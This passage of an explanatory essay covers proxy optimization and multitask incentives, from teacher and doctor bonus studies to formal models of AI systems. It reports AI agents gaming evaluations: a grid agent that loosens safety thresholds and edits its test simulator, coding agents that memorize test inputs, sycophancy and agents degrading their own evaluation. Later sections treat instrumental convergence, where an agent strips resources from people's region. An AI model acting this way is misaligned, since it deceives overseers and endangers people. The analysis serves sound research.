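| Relation between the tasks | C12 | Best bonus rate | Change in measured effort | Change in unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
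| Complements in cost | −0.5 | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 |
| Unrelated in cost | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Substitutes in cost | 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |

When the tasks are substitutes, the employer offers a much weaker bonus and still accepts some loss of unmeasured work. Even a test with no noise (σ² = 0) wouldn't solve this problem, because the best bonus rate would be only 0.50 for substitutes, compared with 1 for unrelated tasks. If higher-order thinking were three times as valuable (B2 = 3), the best rate for substitutes would be −0.29, so the employer would want to pay less for higher scores.

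Teachers have their own reasons for doing some unmeasured work, while a system that optimizes only its proxy has none. Unmeasured effort therefore doesn't fall to its minimum, unlike an omitted attribute in Theorem 1, and a modest bonus produces a modest loss.

### When all effort comes from one pool

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a much starker result when the worker's cost depends only on total effort, t1 + t2. They assume the worker is content to put in some effort, say ten hours a week, before more becomes unpleasant. On a fixed wage, the worker doesn't mind how those hours are divided and will follow the employer's instructions. But if one task earns a bonus, however small, the worker spends every hour on it, because an hour there pays more than an hour on the other task and is no more tiring.

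Their Proposition 1 applies this to a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without effort on these unmeasured things, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

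The proof compares three kinds of contract. With a fixed wage, the contractor works as much as is comfortable and divides the effort as the homeowner asks, so the job has some value. With a bonus for punctuality, the contractor attends only to punctuality, and the job is worthless. With a penalty for punctuality, the contractor puts no effort into finishing on time and also works less in total, so the result is again worse than with the fixed wage.

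The school with ten hours to divide shows how large the jump can be. Its true utility is score times curiosity, so it is zero without curiosity. A teacher on a fixed wage who follows instructions to split the hours equally produces a score of 5 and curiosity of 5, for a true utility of 25. If scores earn even a tiny bonus, the teacher spends all ten hours on them, and both curiosity and true utility fall to zero. Real teachers would presumably react less sharply, because an hour of projects is not a perfect substitute for an hour of practice papers in how tiring or enjoyable it is.

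A fixed wage works only if the agent will follow instructions without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider splitting the job. If one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches higher-order thinking, a bonus for basic skills can't draw hours away from higher-order thinking. In their model, employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give stronger incentives to the worker with the measured tasks.

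The way companies pay people gives some support to the model in which measured and unmeasured tasks compete for effort. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. One explanation is that a franchisee loses money if the restaurant deteriorates, whereas a manager on commission could let it deteriorate to raise this year's sales. This fits the model, but the evidence is indirect because it shows only that companies act as if the tasks compete, not whether any manager neglected a task.

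### Bonuses for Indian teachers

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested the prediction in 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned the schools to three equal groups. One group received bonuses based on the whole school's results, another received bonuses based on each teacher's results, and the third received none. The bonuses depended on progress in maths and language and averaged about 3 per cent of a teacher's annual salary.

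After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although scores in those two subjects did not affect the bonus. Work on maths and language may have taken effort away from science and social studies, but if so, something else more than made up for the loss.

The gains don't seem to come from drilling. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both new questions and ones repeated from earlier tests, and on both conceptual and mechanical questions. The researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year and excluded both.

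Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for each pupil's progress in maths and language, almost no difference remained between the bonus schools and the comparison schools in science and social studies. This suggests that the tasks were not complements in cost. Teachers apparently did nothing special for science and social studies. Pupils who read better learned more from their social studies lessons, much as the reading lessons in the earlier school example raised both scores and curiosity.

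Teachers also had plenty of room to increase their total effort. A national survey had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but the teachers who came taught more and more effectively. Muralidharan and Sundararaman had expected incentives to work better under these conditions, because when teachers start from little effort, the gain from more total effort is more likely to outweigh the loss from dividing it less well between tasks. They also thought that preparing for exams and teaching well might not be very different activities in India.

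The experiment doesn't settle what happens to attributes further from the test. The researchers used exams to measure science and social studies, which both depend on reading, but they did not measure curiosity. According to their summary of earlier work, a bonus scheme for teachers in Kenya raised scores, but pupils lost the gains after the scheme ended. The researchers who studied that scheme took this as a sign that teachers had worked for short-term scores at the expense of lasting learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman replied that the effects of almost every educational programme fade when it stops.

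### Bonuses for British family doctors

Britain offered its family doctors much larger rewards. From 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a national payment scheme, linked up to a quarter of their income to targets such as recording the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) followed 42 measures of care, 23 rewarded by the scheme and 19 not, in 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. They projected each measure from its trend in the three years to 2003 and compared the projection with what doctors did.

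In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded measures rose above their projections, while the unrewarded ones did not change overall. By the third year, unrewarded care had fallen below its projected level, with checks such as thyroid tests for patients with dementia an average of 5.6 percentage points below.

These checks had not become rarer. Unrewarded care kept improving throughout, but more slowly than before. The whole country adopted the scheme at once, so Doran and colleagues had no comparison group and had to assume that the old trends would have continued without it. That assumption is open to some doubt, because six of the *rewarded* measures were also below their projections by the third year, and lack of a reward cannot explain that. Some of the shortfall in unrewarded care may therefore reflect a general slowdown.

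*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and reported similar results. For measures that never earned a reward, the median change from the projected level was zero after one year and −1.9 percentage points after three. These figures come from the same 19 measures that Doran and colleagues followed, so they aren't independent confirmation. But the review also cites interviews in which many practice staff reported paying less attention to unrewarded care and to patients' own concerns.

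The review's breakdown by type of care is more informative. After three years, the median unrewarded check was 4.3 points below its projected level, while the median unrewarded treatment measure was only 0.2 below. Many of the treatment measures concerned drugs that doctors should avoid prescribing, such as beta blockers for people with asthma. Ordering and recording a blood test takes time, but leaving a drug off a prescription often takes little or no extra time, so doctors who neglected these safety rules would probably have saved almost no time for their targets. This could explain the difference, but neither study tested it, and the treatment measures varied a great deal.

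Some unrewarded care improved. In several studies in the review, doctors rewarded for an activity with one group of patients began doing more of it with other patients. Ho and colleagues call these "halo effects" and report them for recording risk factors and giving advice on quitting smoking. Staff who have been trained to ask diabetic patients about smoking can easily ask everyone else.

### Bonuses for Californian medical groups

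Evidence from California gives reason not to assume that such spillovers will happen. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, studied groups of doctors that had contracts with the insurer PacifiCare. In 2002 PacifiCare announced bonuses for groups in California that scored well on any of five clinical measures. It supplied about 15 per cent of these groups' revenue. A year later it joined a scheme with five other insurers, and together they supplied 60 per cent. The researchers compared the Californian groups with groups in the Pacific Northwest, where PacifiCare published the same kind of quality reports but paid no bonuses.

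Cervical cancer screening rose under the larger scheme by 3.5 percentage points in the first year and 6.0 in the second, relative to the Northwest. Most of the other rewarded measures did not clearly improve.

Screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, earned no bonus until 2004. The researchers still expected it to rise as well, because a computer system that reminds women about one screening test can remind them about another. But it fell by 2.5 points under PacifiCare's own scheme and by 5.3 points in the first year of the larger one. Eye examinations for people with diabetes, which might also have benefited from reminders, barely changed. The prescribing of drugs for heart failure and high cholesterol also barely changed.

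Mullen and colleagues suggest that adding chlamydia to a reminder system still costs something, and medical groups got no return on it. But this explains only why chlamydia screening didn't rise. For it to fall, doctors or their staff must have stopped doing something they did before, perhaps because the rewarded tests took up their time. The data can't show which explanation is right.

A rewarded task can also lose effort to tasks that earn more. The use of preferred antibiotics earned about a tenth as much as the measures in the larger scheme, and fell by about 3 points. The worker in the model also responds to relative rewards, so giving an omitted attribute a very small weight in the proxy may not protect it.

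### Why unmeasured work rose in some places and fell in others

The unrewarded tasks differed most clearly in what they required. Social studies improved because it depends on reading, which the bonus encouraged. But checking a diabetic patient's blood pressure does nothing for another patient's thyroid. The chlamydia result shows that a shared input isn't enough to improve unrewarded work if someone still has to take an extra step.

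Spare capacity probably mattered too. Many Indian teachers had time at work when they weren't teaching. British practices had already been improving their care for several years, and Ho and colleagues describe the system as short of resources. But none of the studies measured idle time before and after the bonuses, so this explanation for the differences between countries is plausible but untested.

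The studies also differed in the size of the rewards and in how long they ran. A bonus of 3 per cent of salary draws less effort away from other work than one worth up to a quarter of income. In Britain, a study that stopped after one year would have found four of the 19 unrewarded measures below their projections, but no overall shortfall.

The Indian study is the best designed of these, since only it assigned bonuses at random, and it found that results improved in subjects that carried no bonus. The evidence of decline comes from projected trends and comparisons between regions, which makes the size of the declines less certain but doesn't mean they didn't happen. Unrewarded work did not come close to disappearing in any of these cases. But teachers and doctors have consciences, habits and professional standards, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent guided only by its proxy.

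### An effort budget for AI systems

Wang and Huang apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI systems. Their argument that unevaluated qualities get too little effort rests on four axioms, which they chose so that no alignment researcher should find any of them deniable:

1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
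4. The system's total effort is finite, so e1 + e2 + ... ≤ B, where e1 is the effort on the first dimension and B is the budget.

A fifth axiom, about tools, supports a separate result. The model also assumes that each quality has its own production function, q = g(e), in which more effort always raises q, but each additional unit raises it by less.

The system can still value unevaluated qualities. Wang and Huang use a number λ, between 0 and 1, to measure how far the evaluation replaces the designer's goals in driving the system's behaviour. If w is a quality's true weight and r its weight in the evaluation, the system acts as if the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w for an evaluated quality and (1 − λ)w for an unevaluated one. By their Proposition 1, the system never gives an unevaluated quality more effort than the ideal division would, and the total value of its work is below the ideal.

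Suppose a coding system has ten units of effort to divide between passing tests, which its developer evaluates, and writing readable code, which nobody evaluates. Each quality equals the square root of the effort it receives. Both have a true weight of 1, and passing tests also has an evaluation weight of 1. Total true value is highest, at 4.47, when each receives five units.

| λ | Effort on passing tests | Effort on readability | Total value | Shortfall from the ideal |
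|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | 22.6% |

Proposition 1 applies to all three rows. It guarantees some shortfall, but the shortfall can be too small to notice or large enough to ruin the code. Its size depends on λ and the production functions, neither of which the axioms determine.

### Whether the budget axiom is undeniable

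The fourth axiom is true as stated, since no computer can do infinite work. But the proof needs the budget to *bind*, meaning that the system runs out of effort while more would still be useful, and a finite budget may not bind. Suppose the system has ten units of effort, and passing tests and readability each stop improving after four. For any λ below 1, the system gives four units to each, which is also the ideal. The shortfall is then zero, even though all four axioms can still hold, since the system would respond to its evaluation if the budget dropped below eight.

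Wang and Huang exclude this case by assuming that more effort always improves every quality. They list this assumption with the production functions, not with the axioms. It is reasonable for a large program or a difficult proof, where there is usually something left to improve, but much less so for a question about when a shop closes.

Like the school's idle hours, spare effort protects an unevaluated quality only if the system has some reason to use it on that quality. If λ were 1, this system would have no such reason, and the code might be unreadable even though nothing competed with readability for effort.

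The distinction between neglect and competition also matters when effort is penalized but not limited. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.25 from the coding system's reward for each unit of effort, sets no budget, and λ is 0.5. With square-root production, the system puts four units into passing tests and one into readability, when the ideal is four of each. If the developer stopped evaluating the tests, effort on them would also fall to one, but readability would stay at one because the two don't compete for effort. With the fixed budget of ten, ending the evaluation would raise effort on readability from two to five. Underinvestment in a quality is therefore not enough to show that it competes with the evaluated ones. Testing for competition requires changing the reward for an evaluated quality and checking whether effort on the neglected one changes.

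The proposition also compares the result with the ideal rather than with what people had before. Suppose an older coding system put one unit of effort into each quality and got a value of 1 for each. The new system with λ at 0.5 has a test score of 2.83 and readability of 1.41. Both are better than before, even though readability is well below its ideal level of 2.24. A developer deciding whether to replace the old system would welcome the change. Neth's Actual Balance condition compares the outcome with the status quo, which is closer to what that developer needs to know.

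Some of the behaviour that Wang and Huang want to explain may have little to do with effort. They discuss *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. If human raters can't tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant error, they will overvalue pleasantness, and in Wang and Huang's model the system will put too much effort into pleasing people and too little into accuracy. But a system that already knows the right answer saves almost no effort by giving a wrong one. In that case, the conflict comes from what the rater likes, and giving the system more resources wouldn't resolve it. The effort model fits better when the system would have to check the answer first.

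Wang and Huang propose experiments that vary a system's budget and the weights in its evaluation, but haven't run them. The results could show which of these explanations holds for a given task.

### Diverted computing capacity in a market

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, assumes that useful and unauthorised work compete for the same resources and asks whether markets would restrain this competition. In his model, a firm gives an AI agent computing capacity A, which the agent divides between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b, so A = a + b. The unauthorised task might be passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity to that task until diverting one more unit would reduce profit by as much as it raised the score.

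If agents everywhere divert effort from useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so agents have more reason to do it. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects all firms, for example through systems they share. This loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores, which makes useful work less attractive.

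These two forces can produce more than one stable outcome. With one set of numbers, agents might divert about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent, depending on how much diversion they expect from others. If agents give their scores a small enough weight, they divert nothing. Pinter asked advanced AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the estimates are a rough guide at best.

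The restraint depends on the agent already caring about profit. Falling wages make useful work more profitable, but an agent that valued only its score would not care about the profit and would divert all its capacity, whatever happened to prices.

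## Feasible sets that grow with capability

A more capable system can usually get more out of the same inputs, or obtain more inputs. A school that learned to teach twice as fast, for example, could have both higher scores and more curious pupils. The two attributes can still compete, because the school decides how to use the gain and its objective counts only the scores.

Suppose the feasible set grows, so that the agent can still bring about every state it could before, along with some new ones. Neither the highest proxy value nor the highest true utility in the set can fall, because the states that had them are still available. But the agent moves to the state with the highest proxy value, and people may value that state less than the one it would have picked from the smaller set. Whether they do depends on the direction in which the set grows and on whether more of the proxy attribute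 can make up for less of the omitted one. Whether they call the result an improvement also depends on the baseline, the state they compare it with.

### Growth that keeps the same trade-offs

Neth's curved frontier becomes a simple model of growth if its limit can rise. Let the feasible states satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ B,

with neither attribute below zero. The world starts at (3, 3), and true utility is x + y, so the start is worth 6. A system that maximizes x ends with y at zero and x at log₂(B − 1). The best state has x and y equal, at log₂(B/2) each.

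| B | State that maximizes x | True utility there | Change from the start | Best possible utility | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −1.75 | 6.64 | 2.40 |
| 65 | (6, 0) | 6.00 | 0 | 10.04 | 4.04 |
| 1,025 | (10, 0) | 10.00 | +4.00 | 18.00 | 8.00 |

Growth here turns a loss into a gain relative to the starting state, but the result falls further short of the best possible state. Neth defines *actual proxy loss* as the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy, and *ideal proxy loss* as the utility of the best state minus the utility of that proxy-maximizing state. As B rises from 20 to 1,025, actual proxy loss falls from 1.75 to −4, while ideal proxy loss rises from 2.40 to 8.

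Ideal proxy loss also measures how much people should be willing to give up for a better objective. If finding out and maximizing true utility requires giving up 3 units, it is worth doing when B is 65 but not when B is 20. So a growing feasible set can make a crude proxy look more successful while raising the value of replacing it.

The gain in the table exists only because people accept x in place of y. Suppose instead that true utility is the smaller of the two attributes, as it might be for food and water, since no amount of food replaces water. The starting state is then worth 3. Maximizing x gives zero true utility for every value of B, although the best possible value rises from 3.32 to 9.00.

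On this frontier, protecting y reduces x by less as B grows. Holding y at 3 lowers the maximum of x by 0.66 when B is 20, by 0.17 when B is 65 and by 0.01 when B is 1,025. This depends on the shape of the frontier. If the school with x + y ≤ 10 got a hundred hours instead of ten, each hour of projects would still take one hour away from practice.

The speed of growth also matters, because an omitted attribute may survive as long as new resources arrive at least as fast as the system can use them. Suppose the school is at (6, 4), with all ten hours in use, and gains one extra hour a week each term. If the system can add only one hour of practice a term, it can use the new hour without taking time from projects. If it can add two, it takes the second hour from projects, which are gone after four terms.

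Joint production gives more lasting protection. In the earlier reading-lesson example, a school that maximized scores on a budget of R = 100 still ended with a curiosity level of √(R/2), or 7.07. If R rises to 400, curiosity doubles to 14.14. That is above the 12.25 of the best state under the old budget, though below the new best level of 24.49. If pupils need a curiosity level of 9 to do well, the richer school reaches it without changing its objective, as would any school with a budget above 162.

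### Growth that opens new exchanges

In the calculation with R, the school gets more money but no new ways to spend it. Growth can do more damage when it removes a limit on how much of the resources could go to the proxy attribute.

Suppose the school with ten hours has only enough past exam papers for six hours of practice a week, so x can't exceed 6. Starting from (3, 4), a system that maximizes scores uses the three idle hours for practice and stops at (6, 4). Cutting projects wouldn't raise scores, because there are no papers to fill the freed hours. Then the school gets a program that writes unlimited practice papers. The system now moves every hour to practice, and curiosity falls to zero.

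Let true utility be √x + √y, so that each additional unit of an attribute adds less, but either attribute has value without the other. The table shows the result for different limits on practice, assuming the system disturbs projects only when doing so raises the score.

| Most hours of practice possible | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 4) | 3.73 |
| 5 | (5, 4) | 4.24 |
| 6 | (6, 4) | 4.45 |
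| 8 | (8, 2) | 4.24 |
| 9 | (9, 1) | 4.00 |
| 10 or more | (10, 0) | 3.16 |

Each row's feasible set contains those of all the rows above it. True utility rises until the limit reaches six hours and then falls, and about two thirds of the fall comes from the tenth hour alone. Anyone who watched the school go from three hours to six would have had good reason to ask for more practice papers, because true utility rose over that range.

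A bigger budget can also open a new exchange if it pays for something that was not worth buying before. The publisher's drills raise scores one per cent more efficiently than reading lessons but do nothing for curiosity. Suppose the publisher also charges a one-off fee of 1 unit for them. With a budget of 100, the school would reach a score of 14.11 with drills and 14.14 with lessons, so it keeps the lessons. With a budget of 400, it would reach 28.32 with drills and 28.28 with lessons, so it pays the fee, and curiosity falls to zero instead of doubling. Each increase in the budget makes pupils more curious until the budget reaches 201, where the school switches to drills.

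Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, give an example in which a model's weakness forces it to produce something good. They study a designer who steers several copies of a language model with rewards and then combines the outputs. The rewards register only coarse features of each output. Let x1 and x2 be two undesirable characteristics and x3 a desirable one, and let the features be

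F1 = x1 + 0.2·x3 and F2 = x2 + 0.2·x3.

The model can't produce the undesirable characteristics, x1 and x2, without at least as much of the desirable one, x3, so x1 + x2 ≤ x3. If the designer rewards F1 and the model's total output is limited to 2, its best choice is (1, 0, 1). A better model with the same output limit that could produce the undesirable characteristics alone would choose (2, 0, 0). The undesirable output would double and the desirable output would disappear, because x3 adds less to the reward than x1 does.

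Growth in the opposite direction can help. In another of Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's examples, the model can't produce the desirable characteristic (x3) without undesirable ones (x1 and x2), so x3 ≤ x1 + x2. One copy produces (1, 0, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1). Keeping only what the two outputs have in common gives (0, 0, 1), which neither copy could have produced alone. Combining outputs has enlarged the feasible set and removed a harmful by-product. But if the by-product were a good thing that the objective omits, separating it from the desirable characteristic would remove its protection. Giving each copy a larger output budget has neither effect, since it scales up the outputs that the designer can obtain without changing the available mixes.

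The researchers tested this with the language model GPT-4o-mini, which listed research papers by topic. One prompt asked for papers on blockchain or cryptography but not distributed systems, and another for papers on blockchain or distributed systems but not cryptography. When the researchers kept only the papers on both lists, 67 per cent were about blockchain and 22 per cent about distributed systems. The closest result they could get from a single prompt had the same share of blockchain papers but 39 per cent on distributed systems. This is a toy task, but it shows that a system of several models can separate attributes that tend to occur together in one model's output.

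### More tools and more qualities to check

Growth can also increase the number of attributes that people care about. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom concerns an AI agent with T tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a payment system. Each tool adds at least one quality that matters, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent pays for the same meeting room that it put in the calendar. If a fraction α of the pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

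N(T) = T + α·T(T − 1)/2.

Their Proposition 2 compares this with what a developer can afford to check. If each check costs at least c, a budget of C(T) pays for at most C(T)/c checks. The share of qualities that the developer checks is then no more than

2C(T) / (αc·T(T − 1)).

If the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, this share tends to zero. Wang and Huang argue that budgets will usually grow this slowly, because adding a tool to an agent takes roughly the same amount of work each time, while checking it against every existing tool takes more as the collection grows.

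The paper proves this much. It also concludes that the distortion in the agent's effort must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. This conclusion relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls, for which the paper cites its Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 establishes only that some distortion exists.

We can test the further claim with the coding system from the effort model, keeping the same square-root production and equal weights. A higher λ again means that the evaluation drives more of the system's behaviour. Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and the developer can check one quality per tool.

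| Tools | Qualities | Share checked | Shortfall from the ideal, λ = 0.5 | Shortfall from the ideal, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5.0% | 27% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3.3% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

When λ is 0.5, the shortfall shrinks as coverage falls, because the few evaluated qualities take up a shrinking share of the total effort and the system divides the rest among the others as the designer would. When λ is 0.99, the system gives almost all its weight to the evaluation, and the shortfall becomes severe as coverage falls over the same range. So adding tools makes it harder to check everything, but whether the work gets worse depends heavily on how much of the designer's goals the system already shares.

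A developer might avoid the problem by giving the agent one overall score for the whole task. Wang and Huang reply that a single score carries only one dimension of feedback, however complicated the evaluator is, and leaves the agent uncontrolled in every other direction. This reply seems too strong, since true utility is a single number. An agent that maximized it would neglect nothing, although the score wouldn't show which part of its work had failed. The difficulty is building a score that reflects every interaction, and checking interactions still takes resources.

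### The conjectured capability trap

Wang and Huang also offer conjectures about an agent that weakens the evaluation itself. They assume that the number of qualities an evaluation effectively covers never rises with the agent's capability, because more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, which is harder to assess. The agent can also spend effort making its work harder to assess.

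They conjecture that an agent puts all its effort into ordinary work until its capability passes a threshold, because until then it gains more from that work than from weakening the evaluation. Past the threshold, the returns to ordinary work have fallen so far that weakening the evaluation gains it more. They also conjecture that if the change is abrupt enough, the value of the agent's work to its designer may fall just above the threshold, in a range they call a *capability trap*.

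The argument for a threshold compares the return on another unit of ordinary work with the return on another unit of manipulation. When very little effort is available, ordinary work has an extremely high return, and when a great deal is available, manipulation may have the higher return. If it does, the two returns must be equal at some level of effort in between. But they could be equal at several levels, in which case manipulation might appear, disappear and reappear as capability grew. Ruling this out requires showing that the net benefit of manipulation always rises with capability, which Wang and Huang have not done in general.

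The assumption about evaluation may not hold either. If developers use systems of similar capability to check the agent's work, coverage could rise as the agent improves. How much this helps depends largely on whether the checking systems share the agent's reasons to hide bad work.

### Capability as knowledge of what is possible

Marklund and colleagues tie catastrophe to an agent's knowledge of its environment. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that makes random changes is fairly safe, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. A highly capable agent can be dangerous if its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds to reduce outages,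 then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now has fewer small outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic one.

Being able to edit the simulator has the same effect as unlimited practice papers. The tests limit how far the agent can lower safety until it can edit the simulator, and then it can give up more safety to get fewer outages.

Their formula for how much a designer must communicate gives a less obvious result. For the agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least

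D / p

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D depends on how good the threshold is compared with what an agent would typically achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least a million times D. Suppose the agent gains new powers that raise p to one in a thousand, with D unchanged. The minimum then falls to a thousand times D, because the proxy has to identify fewer alternatives. Larger powers can therefore reduce this particular burden, though the formula gives only a minimum and the designer may need to provide far more.

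Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that do best on average for an agent with no knowledge of its environment or the designer's wishes. They let the agent pursue its proxy, with a penalty for moving away from those policies. As long as some of the starting policies might be better than others in the actual environment, there is some proxy and some level of optimization that beats the starting value, however little information the designer can provide. The table for practice papers has the same pattern, with the best result at an intermediate limit. The theorem shows only that a suitable combination exists, so a designer would still have to find the right proxy and know when to stop.

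### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment on this question. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined an agent's power as the range of policies it could effectively search, and varied it mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network. Across nine proxies, greater power lowered the true reward in five cases. In four of those five, the reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

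One traffic simulation again used average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a side road onto a highway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car before it could merge, which sped up highway traffic but kept the people in the stopped car from reaching their destination. Space on the highway is a rival input, so letting one car in slows the others. Networks of either size could physically have stopped the car, but the larger ones were better at finding this trade-off.

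In Riverraid, by contrast, the proxy and true rewards both rose with capability. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks usually shot less, but they flew better, which helped them both survive and pass more checkpoints, which earn points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. They got a high proxy reward without passing any checkpoints, much as the drills raised scores without the lessons that had made pupils curious.

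In the diabetes simulation, the baseline depends on whose interests count. Larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues counted this as a fall in true reward because they took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

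Later work on language models complicates the trend. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of how often coding agents cheat, found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less often. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, though even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible ones.

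That gap was larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that connections between features multiply faster than tests of individual features. This resembles Proposition 2 but doesn't test it directly. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates, which would be a better test.

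Zhao and colleagues count every gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its measured score without doing what the developer wanted. Some agents did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs. But a weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it can't write the harder program. In that case, the visible tests didn't take resources away from making the features work together, and a more capable model could improve on both. This would help explain why stronger models had smaller gaps. Giving the agents more time to search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

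*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but safety did not improve and sometimes declined. Comparing different models may therefore give different results from training one model more. A newer model may interpret its instructions more accurately, and its developer may have trained it not to cheat. More training on the same reward provides neither advantage and gives the model more chances to find what the reward leaves out.

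## Whether a very capable agent must compete for everything

In the school examples, curiosity was protected because the school could not move money between budgets, find a use for idle hours or write its own practice papers. A capable enough agent might do all three. If so, separate resources would protect omitted attributes only from weak systems, and a very strong system would compete with people for everything.

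### The argument from physical resources

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. He expected the drives of advanced systems to include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which is that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals because those goals are useful for so many final goals. Acquiring energy is an example, since energy helps with making paperclips, curing cancer and proving theorems.

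Written out as premises, the case for universal competition is this:

1. The agent can always do better on its objective with more resources.
2. Everything people value depends on matter, energy and space.
3. The agent can take these and convert them to its own use at a profit.
4. Nothing in its objective favours leaving them as they are.
5. Therefore the agent takes them, including the ones that people depend on.

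An objective that omits everything people value meets the fourth premise automatically. The other three premises are claims about the agent's goal, the nature of what people value, and the agent's power over the world.

### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. In the model, the universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can change the region's state, use up resources or produce more. One region affects another only through the agent's pool of resources. The pool can include technology as well as energy and matter, because some actions are impossible without the right machines.

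The agent's utility depends only on the final state and is a sum with one term for each region. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose people live in a region the agent is indifferent to. By Theorem 2, every optimal plan takes at least one resource-producing action there if three conditions hold. First, the agent can extract resources from the region without any permanent loss, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as it took to build them. Second, it can spare the resources needed to start, and the resources it extracts are enough for some plan for the other regions. Third, that plan does better than anything the agent could achieve without those resources.

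A plan that extracts nothing from the people's region can do no better than the best outcome available without that region's resources. The other plan, which uses those resources, does better, and its effects on the region don't lower the agent's utility. So any optimal plan extracts something from the region.

These conditions closely match the earlier test for competition. In their cost function, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent can gain from any resources it frees, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat this as a condition to check.

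A single resource-producing action, such as scooping up a bucket of seawater or buying grain at a fair price, is enough to satisfy Theorem 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent takes everything. The paper uses a toy example called the Bit Universe to show an agent stripping a region almost bare.

In this model, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and gives one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose the agent has one four-bit region and people live in another. The agent values only the number of 1s in its own region, which starts as 0000. Without touching the people's region, it can burn two of its own bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can flip all four of its own, for a score of 4.

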